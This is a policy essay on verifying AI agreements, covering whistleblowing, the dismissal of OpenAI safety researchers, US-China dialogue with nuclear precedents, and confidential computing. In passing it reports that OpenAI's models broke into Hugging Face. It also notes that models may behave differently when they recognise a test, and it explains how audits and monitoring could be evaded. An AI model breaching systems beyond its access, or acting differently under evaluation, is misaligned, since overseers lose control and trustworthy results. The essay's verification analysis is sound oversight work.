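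Hardware security specialists are especially scarce. One academic interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that the United States had 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students, and thought only a handful of groups were very good at attacking hardware. Another estimated that Europe had at least 200 researchers.

Individuals can work on some problems with only a public model and a few rented chips. One is how to stop rounding from making honest re-runs fail to match. Baker and colleagues suggest converting the model to whole numbers, which normally add up to the same total in any order. Order can still matter when a total grows too large for the chip. If the chip caps totals at 127, then 127 + 50 − 50 gives 77 when it adds the 50 first, but 127 when the two 50s cancel first. Letting large totals wrap round, as a car's mileage counter does, avoids this. A student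 could run an open model this way on several types of chip and publish every remaining mismatch.

Other work, such as looking for flaws in published designs, needs no equipment. For example, an operator that doesn't want to store all its users' requests might keep only the records whose cryptographic commitments fall within a certain range, which should amount to a random sample. Baker and colleagues found that the operator could make tiny changes to harmless records until their commitments fell within the range, and so choose what the Verifier would see. Anyone who reads the designs closely could find more flaws like this, and prizes or bounties could pay for the work.

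Individuals have already made useful contributions, such as Liang Song's proof system and Will Depue's work on tracing models to restricted chips.

Individuals can enter the field through workshops like the one in Berkeley, which independent researchers attended. One participant had earlier described a network tap in a blog post, and by the time of the workshop a team was writing a more detailed paper on the subject. Participants also discussed whether to build demonstration taps from programmable network cards, which are easier to experiment with, or from FPGAs, which are more secure. A newcomer could help by building one of each. The field needs more people but is also short of money, so newcomers may struggle to find paid positions.

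### Pressure from inside companies

AI companies compete for a small number of researchers, which gives those researchers some influence. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that companies fear their staff will decide they are the "bad guys", making it harder to keep and hire people. There is some evidence for this. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

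The largest joint effort by employees of AI companies is *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. It asks the US government to back an international effort to build the tools, both technical and political, that would let countries "deliberately pace" the most advanced work on automating AI research. The letter argues that society may need the option to slow down and that no company or country wants to do so alone, but it does not ask anyone to slow down yet.

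SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported that the open letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day. Of these, 267 were anonymous, according to a copy of the list saved in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). By early August, Willison put the total at 1,324. In an early count quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Andrew Trask found that about 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. These shares are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn.

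The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The letter is weaker evidence that staff can change a company's position, because some of the people in charge already agreed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording.

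#### What followed the letter

The letter led two companies to take a public position on it. Anthropic said it supported the petition. OpenAI said the world might one day need to pace AI development and it hoped to contribute to government-led work on the tools. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately reply, according to Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

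It is much harder to credit the letter with what happened in September. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Amodei published an essay on 12 September calling for AI companies to slow their rollouts. Altman promised the same day to give outside evaluators more access to OpenAI. But by then an outside investigation had revealed the scale of the Hugging Face breach, and an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned with a widely read warning about human extinction. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) presents Altman's promise as a response to the safety concerns of that summer.

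The White House accord came two weeks later. The terms listed in Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) deal with controls and audits inside companies. Neither those terms nor the milestones that Reuters reported in December include the international effort that the letter requested.

### Whistleblowing as verification

Employees can tell a Verifier about violations that no sensor has picked up, but only if they know about them. Baker and colleagues list who would probably know about different violations. The table applies their list to the data-centre claim.

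| Violation | People likely to know |
|---|---|
| The operator lies about which model answers users, or about its test results | Researchers and engineers on the declared work, the officials who ordered the lie, and anyone who helped to fool the monitoring equipment |
| The operator trains a model secretly in a declared data centre | Researchers and engineers on the secret work, the officials who ordered it, anyone who helped to hide it, and the staff who manage the chips |
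| The operator has a second, secret data centre | The same kinds of people, plus builders, guards, maintenance workers, suppliers, and finance and legal staff |

Whistleblowing is therefore most promising against secret data centres, which network taps and attestation cannot detect. Suppose each person who knows about a violation has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it. If 200 people know, the chance of at least one report is 87 per cent, compared with less than 10 per cent if ten people know. If careful selection and fear cut each person's chance to 0.1 per cent, the chance of a report with 200 people falls to 18 per cent.

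#### One anonymous bit from each insider

Harack and colleagues describe a design that would protect both the informants and the Prover's secrets. Many insiders would go to a neutral site, where each would anonymously give one bit of information. For example, 300 of the operator's employees might each answer yes or no when asked whether they knew of any undeclared training. One bit is far too little to carry a trade secret, and if the Prover couldn't link answers to people, it wouldn't know whom to punish.

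But inspectors would not learn where to look from a yes, and some yeses would be wrong. If 1 per cent of the 300 answered yes by mistake or out of spite, an honest operator would face about three accusations. The Verifier would probably have to treat a few yeses as a reason for closer checks, not as proof.

The Prover could also send only loyal staff, threaten staff beforehand, or send only people who didn't know about the secret work. Baker and colleagues suggest that the Verifier could use publication records and social media to check whether the right people had come, and question them to see whether they knew what their jobs required. Every visit could also last the same amount of time, so that a long conversation would not give an informant away. Sending all staff would be impractical at a company like TSMC, which has around 100,000 employees.

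Employees might also miss a false declaration because they have never seen it. Baker and colleagues propose letting them use a supervised computer to read the parts about their own work, with the screen hidden from both sides' representatives. The Verifier would take a cryptographic commitment to the file to check that the operator had not shown its staff a different version.

None of this would help if the people who attended really knew nothing. Baker and colleagues are unsure whether incentives for whistleblowers could overcome a major effort to limit what each employee knows and secure their loyalty. Rewards could also encourage false accusations, so whistleblowers would receive them only when someone else could confirm the report.

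### What the law protects

Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal activity. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that these laws did not help them, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Someone who reports a secret training run could have the same problem until a law or treaty forbids such runs.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is meant to close part of this gap for large AI developers. It protects employees who report a serious danger to public safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. A safety researcher would probably qualify, but a data-centre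 technician who noticed a secret training run might have to rely on ordinary law.

A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report security weaknesses, breaches of federal AI law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

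### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

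Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account. OpenAI suspected that someone had leaked details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their phones and saw that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal. Balesni says the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, whom METR had hired to help examine the records of the breach. Greenblatt denies leaking any confidential information to the press.

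Korbak says OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about a safety proposal, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it immediately.

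OpenAI says that all three researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it also says the breach went beyond what the researchers had described. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

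The accounts do agree that messages on Signal, an app OpenAI had not approved for this use, were part of the reason for the firings. Clear rules on how to talk to evaluators could have prevented at least that dispute. The three researchers asked OpenAI for such rules in a letter quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, and OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's main recommendations. Baker and colleagues make a similar proposal for treaties, in which the Prover and Verifier agree beforehand on what an employee may disclose.

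Anthropic's new agreement with METR is an example of what the rules might look like. METR's staff get access much like an employee's, and Anthropic's own staff should share information with them, except in categories such as model architecture. This helps employees know what they can say. But the dismissed researchers were worried about new architectures that would make a model's reasoning harder to monitor, and under a rule like Anthropic's, METR might not hear about those architectures.

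Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups. If so, evaluators may lose the people best able to tell them which records to request. Twenty House Democrats have since asked Altman to protect whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026).

### Customers and voters

Customers can ask for proof that they are getting the model they pay for. If the model is open, they can already check by running a copy and comparing the replies. If it is closed, they need the supplier's cooperation. There is little evidence so far that customers' demands have changed what AI companies do.

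Voters have had a more visible effect. In an NBC exit poll in November 2026, more than half of respondents said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Democrats won both houses of Congress and have promised to investigate AI companies, but it is not clear what laws they will pass. Lau and colleagues think states may move faster.

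A voter who wants independent audits may have more success writing to a state legislator than to a member of Congress, as long as Congress lets states require such audits. Wiblin describes a draft federal bill, which Anthropic had circulated privately, that would stop states from requiring independent evaluations of AI companies.

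## Preparing for agreements between the United States and China

A country can write its own audit laws and keep its own chip registry, but it can't build the equipment to verify a treaty by itself. If American engineers designed a network tap and offered to install it in a Chinese data centre, China would suspect that it was copying secrets. The Americans would trust a Chinese tap no more. Either tap could work perfectly and still be useless, because only one government would have reason to believe its results.

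The two governments could design a tap together, take apart samples of each other's taps, or install one made by each side and accept only matching results. Each option requires engineers from both countries to work together long before an agreement takes effect.

### What the two governments have discussed

The first official US-China talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the American administration changed. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to the talks being staffed by generalist diplomats and White House officials, without institutions that had technical skill and authority over frontier models.

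President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 and agreed with Xi to start a new dialogue on AI between the governments. SCMP's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reports that both countries worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI. Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but Washington did not at first issue a matching statement.

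The United States and China held the first round of their AI dialogue in September as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent chaired it. Xi then made a state visit to Washington, where the leaders agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported on 26 September.

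Bessent described the American agenda on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. He also said either government should be able to alert the other directly to a serious incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that nobody had publicly said who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what should happen after an alert.

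Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent later said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Both governments had by then confirmed another round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

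Verification does not appear in the agendas and summaries the governments published. The planned exchange on testing comes closest to it, because the two countries would find it easier to agree on which results to trust if they understood each other's tests. The military understanding would be especially hard to verify, like any rule on AI in weapons.

### From shared goals to checkable claims

Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that works on international cooperation on AI safety, published a paper on what the talks had left out. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by twelve scholars from China, the United States and other countries, draws on past cooperation to explore what the two countries could verify about each other's AI. It also examines how to turn goals into concrete claims that someone can check.

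For example, both governments might want to stop AI from helping terrorists make biological weapons. An inspector could not verify that goal directly, because it does not specify what evidence would count. The claim "Every model on public sale has passed the agreed biological test" is much easier to check. It specifies which models must have passed which test, so the inspector would know which records to request. But it covers less than the goal, since a model might pass the test and still help a terrorist.

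Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary ways to check such claims, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Of the tools that exist or are being developed, audits and interviews fit most naturally under oversight, cryptographic methods under proof, and taps and secure chips under infrastructure. The table sorts some of these tools this way for three hypothetical claims.

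| Claim | Oversight | Proof | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every model on public sale has passed the agreed biological test | Auditors watch the test and read its records | A proof that the model answering users has the tested weights | A secure enclave runs the test and signs the result |
| This data centre serves an approved model and trains nothing | Inspectors check the equipment and interview staff | Proofs that sampled replies came from the approved model | Network taps record the traffic for re-runs |
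| Each government reports serious AI incidents within three days | Investigators compare company records with the alerts | Commitments to the logs show whether anyone rewrote them | Monitoring equipment keeps its own record of alarms |

None of the three methods in the second row would be enough alone, which is why the approaches need each other.

Shih and colleagues also advise on how to advance research on verification that both countries can trust. They acknowledge that some mechanisms are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements both sides will accept requires more research, testing and contact with officials and industry. Contact with industry matters because companies own most of the data centres and chips.

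### The case Chinese scholars make

Several Chinese scholars want to build verification tools without waiting for relations to improve. Dong (2026), in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, argues that cooperation should come before rebuilding trust, contrary to the usual advice. During the Cold War, governments used seismic monitoring, satellite images and inspections because they did not trust each other.

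Dong, who works at Tsinghua University, writes that the Chinese government suspects safety tests built around American companies' closed models of serving those companies' interests, while the American government sees Chinese safety pledges that no outsider can verify. Dong wants checks that are "continuous, independent and jointly designed", and suggests that scientists from China, the United States, Europe and Singapore decide together which abilities to test and what evidence to require before a model is released.

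If American standards bodies wrote the tests alone and invited China to adopt them later, they would confirm the suspicion Dong describes, even if the tests were good.

Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua, also supports practical cooperation alongside competition. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) calls it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without official talks on the subject. Xiao sees some agreement among developers, noting that the heads of two Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek and Z.ai, have publicly stressed safety evaluation. These essays show that scholars at a leading university can argue publicly for joint checks, though the essays do not commit the Chinese government.

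### Two precedents from nuclear arms control

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. A Soviet factory at Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile that resembled it. The treaty let up to 30 American inspectors live beside the factory and watch its gates. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

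Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, had worked on equipment for monitoring factory gates before the two governments signed the treaty. Inspectors started work in July 1988, a month after it took effect. An X-ray scanner for looking inside the missile canisters was not ready until early 1990. That March, three missiles left the factory unscanned while the governments argued over how to operate the scanner. One government could prepare much of the equipment alone, but it had to negotiate how to use it on the other's missiles.

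American inspectors at the Votkinsk missile factory learned what they needed to know by watching the gates, without seeing the production line. A network tap at the edge of a data centre works on the same principle. However, a trained model fits on a pocket-sized drive, so inspectors at a data centre could not ignore small objects the way those at Votkinsk could ignore any vehicle too small to hold a missile.

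#### The Joint Verification Experiment

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons, but the treaty still had not taken effect in 1988. American officials suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. The Soviet government preferred to measure explosions with seismic readings from a distance, while the American government wanted to put a cable in the ground close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the rate at which the cable shortens indicates the size of the explosion.

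They settled the argument by trying the methods at each other's test sites. Scientists made preparatory visits in January 1988. On 17 August a Soviet team measured an American explosion in Nevada, and on 14 September an American team measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan. In June 1990 the governments signed new rules that allowed both methods, and the treaty took effect in December, 16 years after it was signed.

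The 1990 rules also addressed the fear that visitors might use their instruments to spy. The visitors brought two identical sets of equipment, and the host chose which set they would use and kept the other to examine. If the visitors had hidden something in one set, the host would have had an even chance of examining that set, and hiding something in both would have guaranteed discovery. This procedure would suit network taps very well.

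#### What is different about AI

An underground explosion happens once, and inspectors need only one number to check it against the limit, whereas a data centre runs continuously and its chips can change tasks in minutes. Dong adds that AI models are opaque, change quickly and may behave differently when they recognise a test, so one successful measurement would not stay valid for long.

Secret AI research can also be harder to detect than a secret nuclear test. Seismometers in other countries could pick up a large nuclear explosion, but some AI research leaves almost no trace. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to work out about half of the new methods behind two well-known models. Verifying an agreement to restrict such research would have to rely more on information from people.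 This has precedents, including the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives inspectors the right to interview a facility's staff.

### A first exercise for AI

The two countries could run a similar experiment on computers that hold no secrets. They might choose a university cluster of 64 chips in each country. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, each cluster would draw about 90 kilowatts. The American cluster could use Nvidia chips and the Chinese one Huawei chips, so neither side would have to export restricted processors. Both would run models with public weights.

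The claim to check would be that the cluster serves an approved model and trains nothing. The exercise could then proceed as follows:

1. The visitors bring two identical network taps. The host picks one for installation and takes the other apart.
2. The host schedules ten sessions and tosses a coin before each one. On heads it only serves the model, and on tails it also trains another.
3. Before each session, the host gives the visitors a cryptographic commitment to the result of the toss. It includes a long random number in the commitment, because otherwise the visitors could try both possible answers and see which one matched.
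4. The visitors study the tap's records, re-run a sample of the declared requests and write down a verdict.
5. After the tenth session the host reveals its choices. The teams publish every verdict, including the wrong ones, and then swap roles.

Visitors who guessed would get all ten sessions right about once in 1,024 attempts, and at least nine right about once in 93. Ten sessions would therefore be enough to show that the equipment was detecting something, but not to measure its error rate precisely.

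The exercise would also measure how often honestly reported results fail to match when a Chinese chip re-runs an American chip's calculations, or the reverse. Neither country can easily measure this alone. Even mixing two types of Nvidia GPU made it harder for DiFR to detect small deviations. If the mismatch between Nvidia and Huawei chips proved too large, each side would need trusted samples of the other's hardware for its re-runs.

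In the first ten sessions, the host would not try to hide the training. The 1988 experiment was similar, since it was meant to compare measurements, not to catch a cheat. A second round could let the host disguise its training as ordinary service and let the visitors add other sensors. Success on 64 chips would still be little evidence that the method works at a site with 10,000, which would have far more traffic and many more places to hide equipment.

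### What governments can do at little cost

**States can let scholars from both countries meet.** Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held 14 unofficial dialogues on AI since October 2019, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). They have also compared what each country means by common AI terms. Inspectors would need this comparison, because an agreement that banned "training" would soon fail if one side thought the word excluded small adjustments to a finished model.

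Unofficial contacts can also lead to measurements. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American nonprofit, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up seismic stations near the Semipalatinsk test site, two years before the official experiment. The governments mainly had to give permission. For AI, the American and Chinese governments could issue visas promptly and confirm in writing that their security services do not object to an approved meeting.

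**Researchers should check that the law permits joint work.** The Asia Society reports that American officials used export rules to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model. The Commerce Department's November rules restrict remote access to certain advanced chips. A Chinese researcher who logged in to an American cluster to examine a tap's records might break such rules without realising it. American export rules generally exempt published research, which is another reason to work on open designs. China's 2023 counter-espionage law covers documents relating to national security, and a researcher may not know whether that includes a report on a Huawei server's weaknesses. Each government could publish guidance naming permitted activities, or approve a specific exercise beforehand.

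The Asia Society argues that in both countries the people who know how to test frontier models lack authority, while the agencies with authority lack that expertise. It warns that a leader's endorsement then produces "a channel rather than a process". Either government could make a small team of engineers, lawyers and diplomats responsible for preparing agreements, without waiting for the other. The team could start by defining what counts as a reportable AI incident.

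### The risk of leaking useful technology

Joint safety research can help a rival build better AI. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives two examples. A test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks can also be used to train models to do so. Research on how models work internally has in a few cases led to more efficient designs, which would particularly help Chinese developers who cannot buy the best chips.

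Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues judge verification mechanisms to be among the more suitable areas for joint work between rivals (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025). They examine four risks of cooperation: it might advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help one rival more than the other, expose sensitive information or give someone an opportunity to do harm. A network tap, for example, does not make a model more capable, and engineers can test the tap without using a secret model.

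Verification research also carries risks. Engineers who learn to break into an AI server to test its seals also learn something useful for stealing a model. Making cryptographic proofs faster might involve better software for running models on cheap chips. Intelligence officers could pose as engineers during visits to a data centre, and buyers already suspect that foreign hardware contains back doors.

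The two sides could reduce these risks by dividing the work. They could jointly design and publish the taps, data formats and test procedures, while each side attacked its own country's chips in private and disclosed only whether a proposed defence had held. A government might conceal a flaw it hoped to exploit later, so people whom both sides accept would still need to test important defences.

### Is political will the real obstacle?

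The main objection to this preparation is that the governments do not want an agreement that would need it. After the September summit, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He also said he was "not looking to open it up" to China while America was ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers binding, enforceable agreements probably impossible at present. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, calls an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

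The history of arms control gives this objection some support, because it shows that governments can have good means of verification and still decline to use them. Most of the worldwide monitoring network for the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is working, but the treaty has never taken effect. Scher notes that any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but none has ever done so.

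Leaders' willingness to make an agreement may depend partly on what they would have to give up to verify it. Harack and colleagues argue that whether an agreement is feasible can depend on whether states can verify it. An article in Lawfare points to methods of computing on private data that would let the United States and China verify compliance with an AI treaty without revealing their secrets. These methods would at least partly address Trump's unwillingness to open American AI to China, but not his unwillingness to slow down.

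The history of the treaty on underground tests supports a limited version of the reply. The treaty was signed 14 years before the scientists exchanged visits, and it took effect less than three years after. But Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power before the visits, and he was far more willing than earlier Soviet leaders to admit foreign inspectors. The experiment probably helped two governments that already wanted to settle the dispute. Doubts about verification contributed to the US Senate's rejection of the comprehensive test ban in 1999, so a president who wants an agreement may still need tested equipment to get it approved at home.

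Chan suggests Trump's confidence in the American lead may make him more comfortable with talks on AI. If so, the opportunity could disappear when the lead narrows. The Carnegie Endowment proposes that, for now, the two countries work on AI safety in parallel. For verification, the two countries could each build a tap to the same published specification, test it on their own clusters and exchange the results. Visits could follow once both governments agreed to them.

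## Which actions pay for the companies that take them

A company can start building verification tools as soon as it expects to make money from them, while two governments may take years to agree on a first visit. Harack thinks AI verification is useful enough to create strong incentives to build it. The business case has three premises: buyers can't see how an AI service treats their data or which model answers them, proof would persuade some of them to buy, and providing that proof costs less than the extra sales bring in.

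### What buyers cannot see

The first premise is the safest. A hospital that sends patient records to an AI company has a contract promising confidentiality, but it can't inspect the servers. Fortanix (2026), which sells confidential computing, reports a survey of "AI leaders" in which 93 per cent knew that ordinary encryption does not protect data while a model is processing it, but only half could fully verify that they had protection at that stage.

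Even an honest supplier may be unable to keep its promise. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay from December 2025, describes how a New York Times copyright lawsuit forced OpenAI to produce 20 million users' chats. A supplier that can't read its customers' chats has much less to hand over.

A buyer also has little way of knowing which model answered, and might notice a cheaper substitute only if the answers became clearly worse.

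### Private AI services already in use

Several large companies now run AI services designed so that even they cannot read users' requests. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, launched in 2024, handles requests too demanding for a phone. In June 2026 Apple extended it to Google's data centres, using Nvidia chips. Meta uses a similar system to summarise WhatsApp messages. In May 2026 it added private conversations with its AI assistant, according to Reuters' *Meta to launch 'Incognito Chat' for private AI conversations on WhatsApp* (2026). Google has a service for phones called Private AI Compute.

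*OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI joined them on 25 November 2026, when it began testing Private Inference with a small group of business customers. The essay on private AI clouds had estimated about a 70 per cent chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic would launch such services by mid-2027.

Outsiders can check some of these services in detail. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to publish all the software for inspection and to give researchers access to live machines through a bounty programme. Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to audit the WhatsApp system before launch. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 issues, eight of them serious.

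In one case, the system loaded some configuration files after measuring the program. A dishonest employee could have used these files to add malicious code, and the attestation would still have looked valid. In another, the attestation didn't show when it was made, so someone who broke into a machine once could have reused its attestation indefinitely. Meta fixed 16 of the issues completely and four partly, and left eight minor ones unfixed. A treaty Verifier could face the same flaws, so these audits are useful practice.

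Most of these products focus on privacy, and buyers can check much less about which model is answering. One exception is 0G (2026), a company that runs open models and signs every reply with a key created inside the protected machine. For the data-centre claim, identifying the model matters more than protecting users' privacy, so the market has made the most progress on the less useful problem.

### Does proof win customers?

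The best survey on this question is *Unlocking the Future of Data Security* (Bues, 2025), which covers 600 IT managers, all of whom work with systems for confidential or regulated data. Bues describes 75 per cent of their organisations as already using confidential computing, but only 18 per cent had it in production, while 57 per cent were still piloting or testing it. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, sponsored the work.

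Among respondents in finance, 37 per cent had confidential computing in production, compared with 29 per cent in healthcare, 21 per cent in government and 8 per cent elsewhere. The likely customers are therefore organisations that a regulator could punish for a leak. This fits the finding that 77 per cent of all respondents were more likely to consider confidential computing because of DORA, a European law on the digital security of financial firms. But only 165 respondents were in France or Germany, the two EU countries in the survey, and only 100 worked in finance, so many of the 77 per cent were probably expressing general approval.

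Proof is also worth less to a buyer who can't check it. In the same survey, the most common challenge was validating attestations, which 84.5 per cent of respondents named. An AI company may have to supply a simple checking tool, or pay an auditor its customers trust, before its attestation helps sales.

Estimates of the confidential computing market vary too much to settle the matter. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Confidential computing* quotes a figure of $24.24 billion for 2025, while GII Research's *Confidential Computing Market by Offering* gives $5.59 billion. Both figures cover much more than AI.

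Investors expect some demand for confidential AI. OPAQUE, which sells it to businesses, has raised $55.5 million in total (OPAQUE, 2026). That is more than twice Milton's highest estimate of what the world has spent on technical verification research for international agreements.

### Does the proof cost less than it earns?

Confidential computing now causes only a small loss of speed. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports up to 98 per cent of normal performance, in line with Asad and Grunseid's results for well-configured software.

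Suppose a supplier spends $100 million a year on chips to serve its model. A loss of 3 per cent would cost it about $3 million. If it keeps 30 cents of every extra dollar of sales as profit, it would need $10 million in extra sales to cover that. Engineers and audits would add to the cost, but they need not be very expensive. The security consultancy NCC Group spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's service, which would cost $250,000 at an assumed $2,500 a day.

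Prices so far give little evidence of whether these services make money. OpenAI has not announced a price for Private Inference. Anthropic does not charge for a related service, which stores customers' data in their own cloud accounts under their own keys. Customers pay only their cloud provider for storage and traffic, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic presumably hopes to recover its costs by winning or keeping customers for its models.

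Mathematical proofs are harder to sell, because 62.5 per cent of the managers in the survey were neither using nor considering zero-knowledge proofs. FlashProve is too expensive to use on every reply, but proving one reply in 10,000 would add only about 0.7 per cent to the GPU bill.

Insurance could add to the return if insurers charged less for verified systems. The evidence for this is very thin. Bues mentions that auditors' views of a company's risks can affect its cyberinsurance premiums, but gives no example of an insurer offering a discount for confidential computing.

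### Foreign markets, shared paperwork and rivals

Some sales are impossible without verification. Many businesses have to keep their data on their own premises, but the owner of a secret model will not send the weights to a building it doesn't control. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* explains that this often limits such businesses to open models or ones they build themselves. Confidential computing can protect the weights on the customer's premises, which lets the model's owner sell to these businesses.

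Foreign governments have a similar problem when they buy access to a model in another country. Harack and colleagues suggest that the seller's hardware could supply several separate streams of evidence that it is configured as agreed and copies no data without permission. This might help an American or Chinese company sell to a cautious third country, but it would not remove the buyer's fear that the seller's government might one day cut off access.

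Harack also imagines companies using the same verification equipment to show that they comply with corporate standards, domestic laws and international agreements. This would save a company money only if regulators accepted the same evidence, and companies now have no assurance that regulators will.

The remaining motive concerns rivals more than customers. As the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes, companies bound by rules want their rivals to be bound too. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports experts' view that no company can credibly slow down alone, because it would lose ground to less cautious competitors. Verification is valuable here only if rivals install it too, because a company that proves only its own restraint pays for the verification and gets very little of the benefit.

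### Where customers stop paying

The review of Google's service shows the limits of commercial demand. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, found strong protection against a rogue employee. But Google "as a whole organization" could still choose to expose users' data, since it designs the AI chips and runs the system that authorises the software. The reviewers knew of no "commercially reasonable" protection that Google had left out. Computing on encrypted data would remove the need to trust Google, but it is far too slow for AI.

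Most phone users can accept that. In a treaty, the Verifier worries about this very case, in which the whole organisation has decided to cheat, perhaps on its government's orders.

AI companies have their own reasons to keep out foreign spies, because they could lose their lead if a model were stolen. They will pay for guards, strict access rules and better defences against hackers. But it is hard to see which customer would pay for evidence that stays reliable even if the building's owner tries to falsify it.

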